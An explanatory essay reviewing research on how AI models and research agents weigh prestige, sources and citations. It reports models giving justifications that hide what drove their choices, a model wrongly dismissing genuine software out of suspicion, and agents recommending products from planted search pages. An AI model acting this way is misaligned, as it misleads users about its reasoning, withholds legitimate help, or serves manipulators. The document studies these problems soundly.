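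If the filled-in values could affect patients' treatment, a wrong result could do far more harm, and $365 would be well worth spending. But a rerun alone would not be enough, because it would miss nine out of ten wrong results. A test on the hospital's own records that caught eight out of ten would save $800 on average, even with only $2,000 at stake, so the agent should do that test first if it can't do both.

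Even a $2 rerun isn't worthwhile if the hospital needs the paper only for a sentence of background, or has to use the 2019 method whatever the agent finds. Expensive reruns can also be poor value because they may be unlikely to succeed. For RECLAIM's most demanding papers, agents were allowed 96 hours on a high-end processor and reproduced the result in only one of 48 attempts.

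## A test of prestige in AI paper recommendations

Human reviewers judge the same manuscript more favorably when it has a famous name on it. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues tested whether authority cues also sway language models. They gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with a list of ten papers, and asked for the one paper that best addressed the question. Then they changed the authority cues, but not the titles or abstracts, and asked again.

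### One question, three versions

Each list had three papers of high standing, three of middling standing, two of low standing and two "emerging" papers from 2024 or later. The model saw each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

In the swapped version, papers of high and low standing exchanged their authority cues. In the inflated version, papers of middling standing got h-indices of 50 to 80, three to five times their real citations, and elite affiliations and venues. One question was "What techniques improve sentiment analysis for product reviews with conflicting opinions?" Here are three of its ten papers, with each cue before and after the change:

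| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Extra training of the BERT model for sentiment analysis | Sentiment analysis with BERT | Sentiment analysis with large language models |
| Change | Swapped with B | Swapped with A | Inflated |
| Venue | NAACL → Appl. Comput. Eng. | Appl. Comput. Eng. → NAACL | EMNLP (unchanged) |
| Citations | 767 → 60 | 60 → 767 | 22 → 110 |
| Highest h-index | 167 → 7 | 7 → 167 | 4 → 77 |
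| Authority score | 0.912 → 0.157 | 0.157 → 0.912 | 0.373 → 0.737 |

A model's choice flips if it picks paper A in the original version and any other paper in the swapped version. The flip rate is the share of choices that flip. The papers stayed in the same order in all three versions, so their position on the list can't explain a flip.

The authority score combines five cues, weighted using a pilot in which the ten entries on each list had the same title and abstract and differed only in their authority cues. Venue had the largest weight (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), citations (0.14) and affiliation (0.03). The two h-index measures together outweigh venue. The pilot covered five topics and three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), so this ranking of cues may not hold for larger models. In a separate experiment on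 how models weigh conflicting sources, a venue's tier made a negligible difference.

The cues had modest effects even in the pilot. A venue one standard deviation better multiplied a paper's odds of selection by about 1.24, which would raise a 10% chance to about 12%.

### How often the choices changed

Swapping the cues changed 39.2% of the choices, and inflating them changed 21.7%.

| Model | Changed after swapping | Changed after inflation | Chose an inflated paper |
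|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 26.9% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.3% |

The 39.2% is an average over three sets of instructions, two of which told the models to ignore prestige. With the neutral instructions, which are closest to ordinary use, the flip rate was 44.2%.

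The three frontier models, at the top of the table, changed their choices least. Jinadu and colleagues also tested a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, which had a flip rate of 37.6%, similar to those of the small open models. So the frontier models probably did better because they are more capable or better trained, not just because they are commercial products.

### How much of this is chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model picks one paper nine times in ten and a second paper otherwise, two runs of an identical prompt will disagree 18% of the time. Jinadu and colleagues left each model's sampling at its default settings and ran each version of each question only once, so they have no direct measure of how many choices would have changed even with an identical prompt.

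Their other results give a rough idea. Random changes should mostly cancel out in the totals, since a paper that loses some choices by chance will gain others. The totals for each group of papers, sorted by their real standing, changed a lot, however:

| | High | Middling | Low | Emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the list | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of choices, original version | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
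| Share of choices after swapping | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of choices after inflation | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Prestigious papers lost 19.6 percentage points when they carried the cues of obscure ones. Chance can't plausibly explain a shift that large over nearly 6,000 choices, so the cues must account for at least half of the 39.2%.

For each model, the flip rate in the inflated version is an upper limit on the rate of random changes, because it also includes any effect of inflation. Subtracting it from the flip rate in the swapped version leaves 10 percentage points for gpt-5.4, 11 for Gemini and 13 for Claude. These estimates are rough and probably low, but they suggest that authority cues changed about one in ten of the frontier models' choices, and possibly as many as one in four.

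### Attraction or avoidance?

Jinadu and colleagues conclude that models are drawn to prestige, but only 40.9% of the changes after the cues were swapped were to a paper with a higher authority score. One reason seems to be that the models avoided good papers with poor credentials more than they sought out weak papers with good ones. Papers of high standing lost 19.6 points. Papers of low standing, which had received the impressive cues, gained only 8.4 of those points, while papers of middling standing gained 8.2 with no change to their cues. Perhaps the weaker papers often didn't answer the question as well.

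The main evidence for attraction comes from the inflated version, where 68.2% of the changes went to a paper with a higher score. Yet models chose the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 25.6% expected from picking at random. All three frontier models chose them slightly less often than random picking would. Qwen 2.5 accounts for nearly all of the gain, since the other seven models average 25.7%.

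The baseline should also be how often models chose the same papers with their real cues, not random picking. The study doesn't report that rate. The closest figure is the total for all papers of middling standing, which rose by two points.

The description of the inflated version is also inconsistent. In it, inflation alters one paper per list, but an expected rate of 25.6% implies two or three. The inflated papers also can't have received 27.1% of the choices if they were all of middling standing, because that whole group received only 22.8%. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, the 68.2% is weak evidence that inflating a paper's credentials can win it recommendations.

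### Telling models to ignore prestige

The strong version of the instructions was to ignore authors, institutions, h-indices, citations and venues, and to judge only the abstract. It reduced the flip rate from 44.2% to 31.4%. Calculated from the published averages, gpt-5.4's rate was 20.0% under this instruction, barely below its 21.2% with neutral instructions. Claude's fell from 26.4% to 19.2%.

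The strong instruction lowered the flip rate in the inflated version only from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues infer that prompting reduces the effect of swapped prestige but not of inflated prestige. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation. If most changes in the inflated version were random, an instruction about prestige would not remove them.

A milder instruction told models to judge technical merit and to disregard fame, institutional prestige, h-indices and citation counts. It reduced the overall flip rate only to 41.9%, and the rate rose in all three frontier models. Together they changed 29 more choices out of 750, a rise of 3.9 points that was statistically significant for the group (p = 0.02) but not for any one model. Jinadu and colleagues call this a backfire, but the instruction didn't mention venue, the strongest single cue in the pilot. The models might have ignored the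 four listed cues and relied more on venue. Adding "venue" to the instruction would test this, and is worth doing before concluding that telling frontier models to ignore prestige backfires.

### What models say and what they choose

The models also had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. Authority came up in 31.6% of the justifications with neutral instructions, 13.4% with the mild instruction and 7.6% with the strong one. The strong instruction reduced mentions of authority by about three-quarters but the flip rate by less than a third. Jinadu and colleagues call this the "say-do gap" and warn that anyone who checks for bias by reading a model's explanations will underestimate it.

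Some of the gap comes from how they measured it. Both instructions also told the model what to write about. The mild one asked for a justification "focusing only on technical merit", so a model that left out citations was following instructions. The software that counted mentions searched for words that included "recent" and "impactful", which needn't refer to prestige. Random changes also keep the flip rate above zero, but they don't do the same for mentions. If we subtract the inflated version's rates as a generous allowance for noise, the strong instruction cut the remaining flips by about half.

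That still leaves a gap, and the results for venue also suggest one. Fewer than 3% of the mentions of authority referred to venue, although venue had the largest weight in the pilot. gpt-5.4 mentioned authority in 8.3% of its justifications and Claude in 17.5%, but their flip rates were almost the same. If the hospital's agent says it picked a paper for its method, the team can't tell from that whether the journal's name made the difference. The team could find out by removing the name and asking again.

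### When prestige should decide

Jinadu and colleagues count every change as bias because the user asked for the most relevant paper and the model didn't disclose that it had used prestige. They would not call it bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. They didn't measure the papers' quality or relevance, so they can't tell whether prestige made the recommendations worse.

A careful reader's choices would sometimes flip as well. Suppose the hospital's agent finds two equally relevant papers and, before considering venue, thinks the first has a 60% chance of being sound and the second 58%. If the second appeared in a better venue, and the agent gives that a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the second paper's chance rises to 62% and the agent should choose it. Swapping the venues would flip the choice, even though the agent gave venue very little weight. If the chances had been 80% and 50%,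 the same ratio would have raised the second paper's chance only to 55%, and the agent should choose the first paper wherever the two appeared.

A flip rate therefore depends on how closely matched the candidates are and on how much weight the model gives to prestige. Many of these questions probably had no clear best answer, since even the three frontier models, given the same list, agreed with each other on only 61% to 63% of choices. Differences in how closely the candidates were matched might also help explain why the flip rate ranged from 15.7% for questions about attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarisation.

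Using prestige is clearly a mistake when the user has told the model not to, and the frontier models apparently did this in some cases. Letting prestige override a large difference in content is also a mistake, as is counting venue, citations and h-indices as if they were independent. The experiment can't detect these last two mistakes, because it has no measure of content and it changed all the cues together.

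### Passing over the better item

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the harm. They had 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the live web for papers, products and hotels. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing where the item came from. They also fixed the sampling settings and showed each item in every position on the list.

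They first worked out which websites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. Then they looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer and the model chose only one of the two. Models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the worse item came from the disfavoured site and the better one from the favoured site. A disfavoured site generally hurt the better item more than a favoured site helped the worse one, which resembles the avoidance in Jinadu and colleagues' totals.

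Items from different sites may differ in ways that a list of requirements doesn't capture, so Song and colleagues also swapped the site names between pairs of items that met the same requirements. In the searches for papers, models chose the same text 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a favoured site. This is good evidence that the site's name itself affects the choice, but a preference for one website over another isn't necessarily a preference for a better journal or a more famous author.

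One of their shopping experiments suggests why models rely on names. When a user asked for a certain price and neither listing gave one, models sometimes reasoned that the favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Models may similarly use a journal's name to guess the quality of work they can't see. The models in Jinadu and colleagues' study saw only abstracts, and the frontier models answered without extended reasoning. They might rely less on prestige if they could read the full text and reason at length, but the study doesn't test this.

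### Which journals models prefer

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models on pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source names. Models chose a health paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, but a computer-vision paper with that label only 19% of the time. They evidently consider whether a journal suits the subject, as a sensible reader would. There were odd exceptions, such as models ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a machine translation conference, for papers in computational linguistics.

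Even a slight preference for the journal could produce the 96%, because when two texts say the same thing, models have little else to base a choice on. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are bad, and they point out that the preferences could help users find high-quality sources.

They also found that models' direct rankings of sources often differed from the preferences the models showed when choosing between texts. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more followers when it chose articles. In a test with real news stories, telling models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

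Since instructions work so unreliably, removing the names would be safer. The hospital's agent could rank papers from their titles and abstracts alone, then use venues and citations to decide between near-ties. A model may still recognise a well-known title from its training.

### Papers that models remember

Models also favour highly cited papers when they suggest references from memory. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers, anonymized the citations, and asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing references. About 64% of the suggested papers existed. The median citation count of those that did was 1,326 higher than that of the original references, and the difference remained after accounting for features such as publication year and venue.

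A larger study tested GPT-4o on 10,000 papers from many fields. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) report that about 90% of the model's suggested references that existed were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate among the 10,000 papers' own references.

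Some of this bias toward highly cited papers could arise because a model reproduces famous titles correctly and garbles obscure ones, which then count as nonexistent. Only about 43% of GPT-4o's suggestions matched a real paper. To test this explanation, Algaba and colleagues compared the matching suggestions with an equal number of the most cited references in each original paper, and the suggestions still had more citations.

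Later models also favor highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models, and the real papers they cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers and asked six models to replace them. The preference for highly cited papers was strongest when the new sentence supported the cited work. When it disagreed with the cited work, two of the models chose less-cited papers than human authors did. The models also wrote fewer critical sentences than the human authors and often replaced a criticism with an endorsement. An agent that drafts a literature review this way could easily turn a report of a failed replication into support for the original finding.

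Models remember a paper with thousands of citations better because it appears thousands of times in their training text, so these results don't show that models value prestige. But an agent favors popular papers twice if it lists candidates from memory and then sees citation counts when choosing among them. If the hospital's agent recalls the 2019 paper without searching, the team shouldn't count this as evidence for the paper beyond its 2,400 citations, because those citations are probably why the model remembers it. The three-week-old preprint is too recent to be in the model's training data, so the agent can find it only by searching.

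## How models weigh conflicting sources and false citations

The papers an agent chooses may contradict each other. The hospital's agent might read in one paper that the 2019 method is off by 4 units on average and in another that it is off by 10, and it has to decide which figure to believe. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how language models handle such conflicts and how a citation affects what they say about a claim.

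### Conflicting facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by making up both the facts and the sources, so nothing the model had learned in training could help it answer. The model saw two tables about the same fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail. For example, one might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Each table named its source, which was a government office (such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), a newspaper, a private individual or a social media account. The model then had to choose between two answers, A and B.

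A model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it writes one. Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, which reveals shifts too small to change the answer. They did this once without sources and once with them:

preference for A's source = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources

If a model gives table A 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when A comes from the registry and table B from a social media account, it prefers the registry by 15 percentage points. Many models also favour the table in a certain position, so the team showed every pair in both orders.

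The team tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and their rankings of sources were mostly similar. Overall, governments ranked first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. All 13 favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers, while an academic title helped a person only slightly.

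A sensible reader would probably also trust a civil registry on a date of birth. The models handled unanswerable questions less sensibly. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even when neither table had a source and there was no basis for choosing.

### What a repeated claim is worth

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a repeated claim from social media. They did this in three ways and measured how much each changed the models' original preference.

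| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different users | 34 points |
| In one table that named both users | 6 points |
| In two identical tables, from the same user | 30 points |

When the claim appeared in two tables, all 13 models switched to it from the government's version, even when both tables came from the same user. Repetition can easily outweigh a source preference, because some of these preferences are weak. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, originally preferred the government to social media by only 3.4 points.

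Bayes' rule explains why the same user's second table should change nothing. Suppose one of the two dates must be right and both are equally likely at first. If the registry is right 90% of the time, its entry favors its date by 9 to 1. If social media users are right 60% of the time, one user's claim favors the other date by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are 6 to 1 for the registry's date, or 86%.

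A second user who found the date independently would reduce those odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. It would take six such users to outweigh the registry. But if the second table is a copy of the first, it would have appeared whether the date was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 86%. If the second user copies the first half of the time and looks up the date the other half, the ratio is about 1.14 instead of 1.5, and the probability falls only to 84%.

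Independent agreement is often stronger evidence than it is in this example, because people who make mistakes separately rarely make the same one.

By this standard, the models made two errors. The repeated table should have had no effect, but it had almost as much as a second user. And the first two rows of the table describe nearly the same evidence, so the models should have responded to them in nearly the same way. They seem to have responded mainly to how often the text appeared. Telling them to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. (Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples, worked better.)

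A literature search often returns the same finding more than once. The 2019 paper's error of 4 units may appear in its abstract, its results section, a university press release and a dozen later papers that quote it. PaperQA2 splits papers into passages, so a model may read several passages from the same paper. The hospital's agent should count all of these as one piece of evidence because they come from a single experiment. Another team's analysis of the same patient records is only partly independent, since duplicate records could distort both analyses. A test on another hospital's patients is much closer to being independent.

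These results come from open models that did not reason step by step and had no knowledge of their own to draw on. A stronger model that reasons about where each table came from might do better.

### Citations attached to true and false claims

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested models on claims the models may have learned about in training. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, combines 110,282 claims with real and invented citations to make 220,564 prompts. The prompts are split about evenly among the four pairings of true or false claims with real or invented citations. The researchers also tested the models on the claims without citations, for comparison.

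The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Most come from multiple-choice exams, with true claims made from the right answers and false claims from the wrong options. In an invented example, a prompt reads "According to Okafor et al. (2011), the organ that produces insulin is the pancreas", although no such paper exists.

The main result is a rate of "hallucination", a word that usually means a model has made something up. Here the term also covers denying a true claim or accepting a false one, so "error" would be clearer. A second model, Qwen3-8B, received each response with the correct answer and labelled the response as a hallucination or not.

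| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Rise compared with no citation | Errors on false claims with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points | 42.2% |
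| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points | 19.4% |

Invented citations made every model worse on true claims, by 3 to 22 points. Khurana and colleagues say that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but in their figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation.

An invented citation evidently made Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku more likely to reject a claim, whether it was true or false. These models had the largest increases in errors on true claims, but they made fewer errors on false ones, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. If they had simply deferred to citations, they would have made fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. For Claude and Llama, the improvement on false claims offset part of the loss on true ones, leaving them about four points worse overall. Gemma and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds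 of claim.

In this benchmark, invented citations accompany true and false claims equally often (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a careful reader would ignore the citations. Outside the benchmark, an invented reference justifies some suspicion, but it doesn't make a well-known fact false. If the hospital's agent finds that a reference doesn't exist, it should drop the reference and check the claim another way.

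The label also makes it hard to tell what the models did wrong. Suppose a model replies that insulin does come from the pancreas and adds that Okafor's paper confirms it. The judge had information about both the claim and the citation, so it could have marked this reply as a hallucination because of the citation. Some of the rise may therefore come from models that accepted the fact but endorsed the false citation, rather than from models that denied the fact.

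### Why legal claims held up better

Errors on true claims with invented citations were highest in general knowledge, where they reached 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude. Error rates rose least on legal claims, and many of these rises were not statistically significant. Khurana and colleagues suggest that this is because legal writing is distinctive and because models made few errors on legal claims to begin with. The second reason is unconvincing, because a low error rate leaves more room for a rise.

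Whether the citation suited the claim is a better clue. All seven models made more errors on legal claims that cited a source from another field than on those that cited a legal source, although the difference was significant for only five. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7% with legal sources and 36% with others. A model might reasonably doubt a legal ruling that cites a medical journal.

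Mismatched citations also weaken the finding that real citations are harmful. Real citations raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. But the general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic references, so the researchers attached real citations from the other three fields, which had nothing to do with the claims. A model could reasonably object to such a citation, even if it was wrong to reject the claim as well.

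### Does the name of the journal matter?

Khurana and colleagues attributed their invented citations to journals and other outlets at four levels of prestige, but prestige made almost no difference to the models' error rates. No model's rate varied by more than 3.7 points between levels, and none rose or fell steadily with prestige. Yet venue was the strongest cue in the pilot that Jinadu and colleagues ran for their study of paper recommendations. Both tests included Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between the models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

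The difference between the tasks could matter. In the pilot, a model had to pick one of ten papers, so even a slight preference for a better venue could decide between close rivals. In AuthorityBench, it assessed a single claim and could use information from its training. If the cited paper seemed unlikely to exist, the journal's name was irrelevant.

A third task gives some support for this. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had models rate otherwise identical candidates out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave candidates who had published in *Nature* 2.9 points more than those who had published in a little-known journal, and Llama 3.1 8B gave them 0.9 points more. Neither model had shown a steady response to prestige in AuthorityBench. This evidence is weaker, partly because Leyva-Vázquez edits the little-known journal.

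However, a source's status can affect how a model answers factual questions. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions, each followed by a line giving the answer a certain person favoured. The models tended to follow the advice more when the person had more expertise, whether the advice was right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student backed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. It rose by 38 points when the physician backed the right answer.

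It makes sense for a model that is right only 54% of the time to follow the physician, since real physicians are right more often than the ones in this experiment. Another possible reason AuthorityBench found no effect of prestige is that opposite effects cancelled out. If Mammen and colleagues had averaged the 38-point gain and the 36-point loss, they would have found a change of about 1 point and might have concluded that physicians have no influence.

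Khurana and colleagues appear to have averaged true and false claims together in this way when they compared levels of prestige. Suppose a famous journal makes a model 5 points more likely to accept any claim. Errors on true claims would fall by 5 points, errors on false claims would rise by 5, and the total would stay the same. The difference in task probably explains part of the contrast with Jinadu and colleagues' results, but nobody can tell how much without separate figures for true and false claims. The finding means that prestigious venues didn't make the models more or less accurate overall, but they may still have made the models more trusting.

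### When judging by authority helps

Paying attention to authority can also improve answers. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, tested whether models can tell authoritative websites from others. Five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters ranked sites, often from the web address alone. The best rankings correlated at about 0.75 with PageRank, a score based on links. Showing the models text from the sites usually made their rankings of whole lists worse.

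The team then wrote 120 yes/no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D prevents heart disease and cancer. Each came with ten web pages, deliberately chosen to mix high and low PageRank scores. A model answered either from all ten pages or only from those that it had rated highest on relevance, usefulness or authority. It rated authority from the web addresses alone. These are the results when it kept a single page:

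| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 48% | 52% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 52% | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 38% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 43% | 52% | 63% |

With all ten pages, the models did little better than chance. Selecting pages by authority helped every model, and it still helped when they kept three or five pages. Selecting by relevance made four of the five models worse, perhaps because pages that promote a myth often address the question directly.

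With only 120 questions, each figure could be off by about 9 points, but the improvement is too consistent to be luck. However, the test favoured trusting authority, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which obscure websites often mislead people. A major medical centre and a lifestyle blog also differ in reliability much more than two respected journals do, and SCORE found little reason to prefer one respected journal to another.

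PageRank gives a site a high score if many other sites link to it, especially sites with high scores of their own. Like a citation count, it measures attention and standing, not accuracy or official status. For example, the education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a score of only 2 because few sites link to it, though it is the authority on the region's schools. One of the models gave it 9. In Yao and colleagues' data, social media sites had a higher average PageRank (6.0) than government sites (5.7). A model that matched PageRank perfectly would often rank social media above government sites, so a correlation below 1 is partly a good sign.

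Another limitation of PageRank for research agents is that the benchmark scores whole sites, so every paper on a preprint server would have the same score, whether it was excellent or had made-up results. Site scores could help the hospital's agent avoid a bad health blog, but they wouldn't help it judge whether the three-week-old preprint is better than others on the same server.

### When someone plants the evidence

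Some sources in these experiments were wrong, but none had been written to mislead an agent. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested pages written for that purpose. They gave 13 models 44 questions that called for recommending a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology. They included pages they had written to promote a particular product or service among the search results, and counted how often the final answer recommended it. They did not publish these false pages on the open web.

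| Model | Manipulated cases in which it endorsed the product or service |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% |

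On average, the models endorsed the target in 13.4% of cases. The experiment guaranteed that a manipulated page appeared in the search results, so these rates don't estimate how often agents are fooled on the open web. They are more useful for comparing models, which differ widely even within one company's range. Adding standard security advice to the instructions lowered the rate in all three models the team tried it on, but Gemini 3 Flash still endorsed the target in about a quarter of cases.

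Repetition had a different effect here than in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Gemini 3 Flash was no more likely to endorse a product when one source appeared several times, but its endorsement rate roughly doubled as the number of apparently separate sources rose from one to three. It may be better than the older models at recognising duplicates. The tasks also differed, since the repeated text made up at most three of ten search results here but two of three tables in theirs. Either way, an agent can't show that sources are independent by counting names, because one person can be behind all of them. It has to find out where each source got its information, and treat sources that offer no evidence of their own as a single claim.

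An agent that reviews its own answer may not notice the problem. On the consumer technology questions, models that endorsed a manipulated product rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model rated the same answers at 0.30.

A model's low rate on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues also asked about add-on skills for an agent program called OpenClaw. With manipulated search results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a nonexistent skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. It had searched very little in the main test, which suggests that it mostly relied on its training data there, and that data can't have covered a made-up skill.

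Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the false skill every time. But it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with genuine search results, and in eight of them it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills. An agent this suspicious would be safe from planted recommendations, but it might also reject the honest preprint's code just because the code was unfamiliar.

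## Training and testing source assessment

A model that ignored authority cues would lose useful information, such as the difference between a major medical centre and a lifestyle blog, even though it would achieve the flip rate of zero that a developer might want after seeing the experiments on prestige. A model that always followed the cues would use the information in them, but anyone could fool it by faking a cue.

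Suppose half of a set of claims hold up, and a signal points the right way for 70% of them. Three models see nothing but the signal:

| Model | Forecast if the signal is good | Forecast if the signal is bad | Brier score | Yes-or-no answers that flip when someone reverses the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | None |
| Uses it properly | 70% | 30% | 0.21 | All |
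| Overtrusts it | 95% | 5% | 0.27 | All |

The overtrusting model is right as often as the one that uses the signal properly. It still scores worse than the model that ignores the signal, because it is so confident about the 30% of claims that it gets wrong. If *p* is the forecast after a good signal and 1 − *p* the forecast after a bad one, the score is:

0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)²

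A forecast of 90% is as far from 70% as a forecast of 50% is, so it scores the same 0.25.

Neither accuracy nor the flip rate distinguishes the overtrusting model from the good one. A test must therefore have the model give probabilities for two kinds of material. Claims with known outcomes show how good the forecasts are, but not what the model based them on. Paired cases that differ only in a cue show how far that cue moves the forecast. Here the forecast should move by 40 percentage points, so a model whose forecast moves by 0 or 90 is making a mistake.

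How far a signal should move a forecast depends on how strong the signal is. The median indicator in SCORE would justify forecasts of about 54% and 46%, only 8 points apart. A model that answered 70% and 30% based on that indicator would score 0.27, as badly as the overtrusting model in the table. General advice to trust sources more, or to trust them less, can't fix this, because the model has to learn how strong each signal is.

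### Asking in the prompt

The easiest approach to try is adding an instruction to the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that human testers noticed early research agents consistently choosing content farms, which are sites that tailor their pages to search engines, over better sources that ranked lower. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped, though the company gives no figures. The better sources included personal blogs as well as academic PDFs, so a rule favouring prestigious institutions would have missed some of them.

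Controlled experiments have had mixed results. Nearly a third of choices still flipped under the strongest instruction that Jinadu and colleagues tried. Song and colleagues tested two instructions on their shopping requests with missing prices, where five models chose the item from the favoured shop between 69% and 96% of the time. Telling the models that the site had nothing to do with the price changed this rate by at most about one percentage point. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap lowered it by 7 to 23 points.

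The second instruction worked by replacing one unsupported belief with another. Whoever writes it must also already know which shop the model disfavours. For papers, the equivalent would be telling an agent that a little-known journal usually publishes sound work, whether or not it does.

Hiding the source avoids this problem. Song and colleagues removed web addresses and site names from the search results. When they put them back, the models' preference rose by an average of 5.8 points for favoured sites and fell by an average of 5.9 for disfavoured ones. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. If the hospital's team removes the journal's name from a record but leaves the link, it probably hasn't hidden much.

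Developers also give their models general rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites. Claude should also treat instructions in a document as information, not as commands. If a README told agents to recommend the program, Claude should take that into account without obeying it. "Well-established" is an authority cue and a sensible starting point, but the exception for clear evidence is important because attackers have published malware through the approved workflows of real projects.

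In its section on honesty, *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. This is close to the target in the table but includes no numbers. The constitution also says that Anthropic might write more specific guidelines on weighing search results, and that it may use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight Anthropic wants Claude to give a journal's name.

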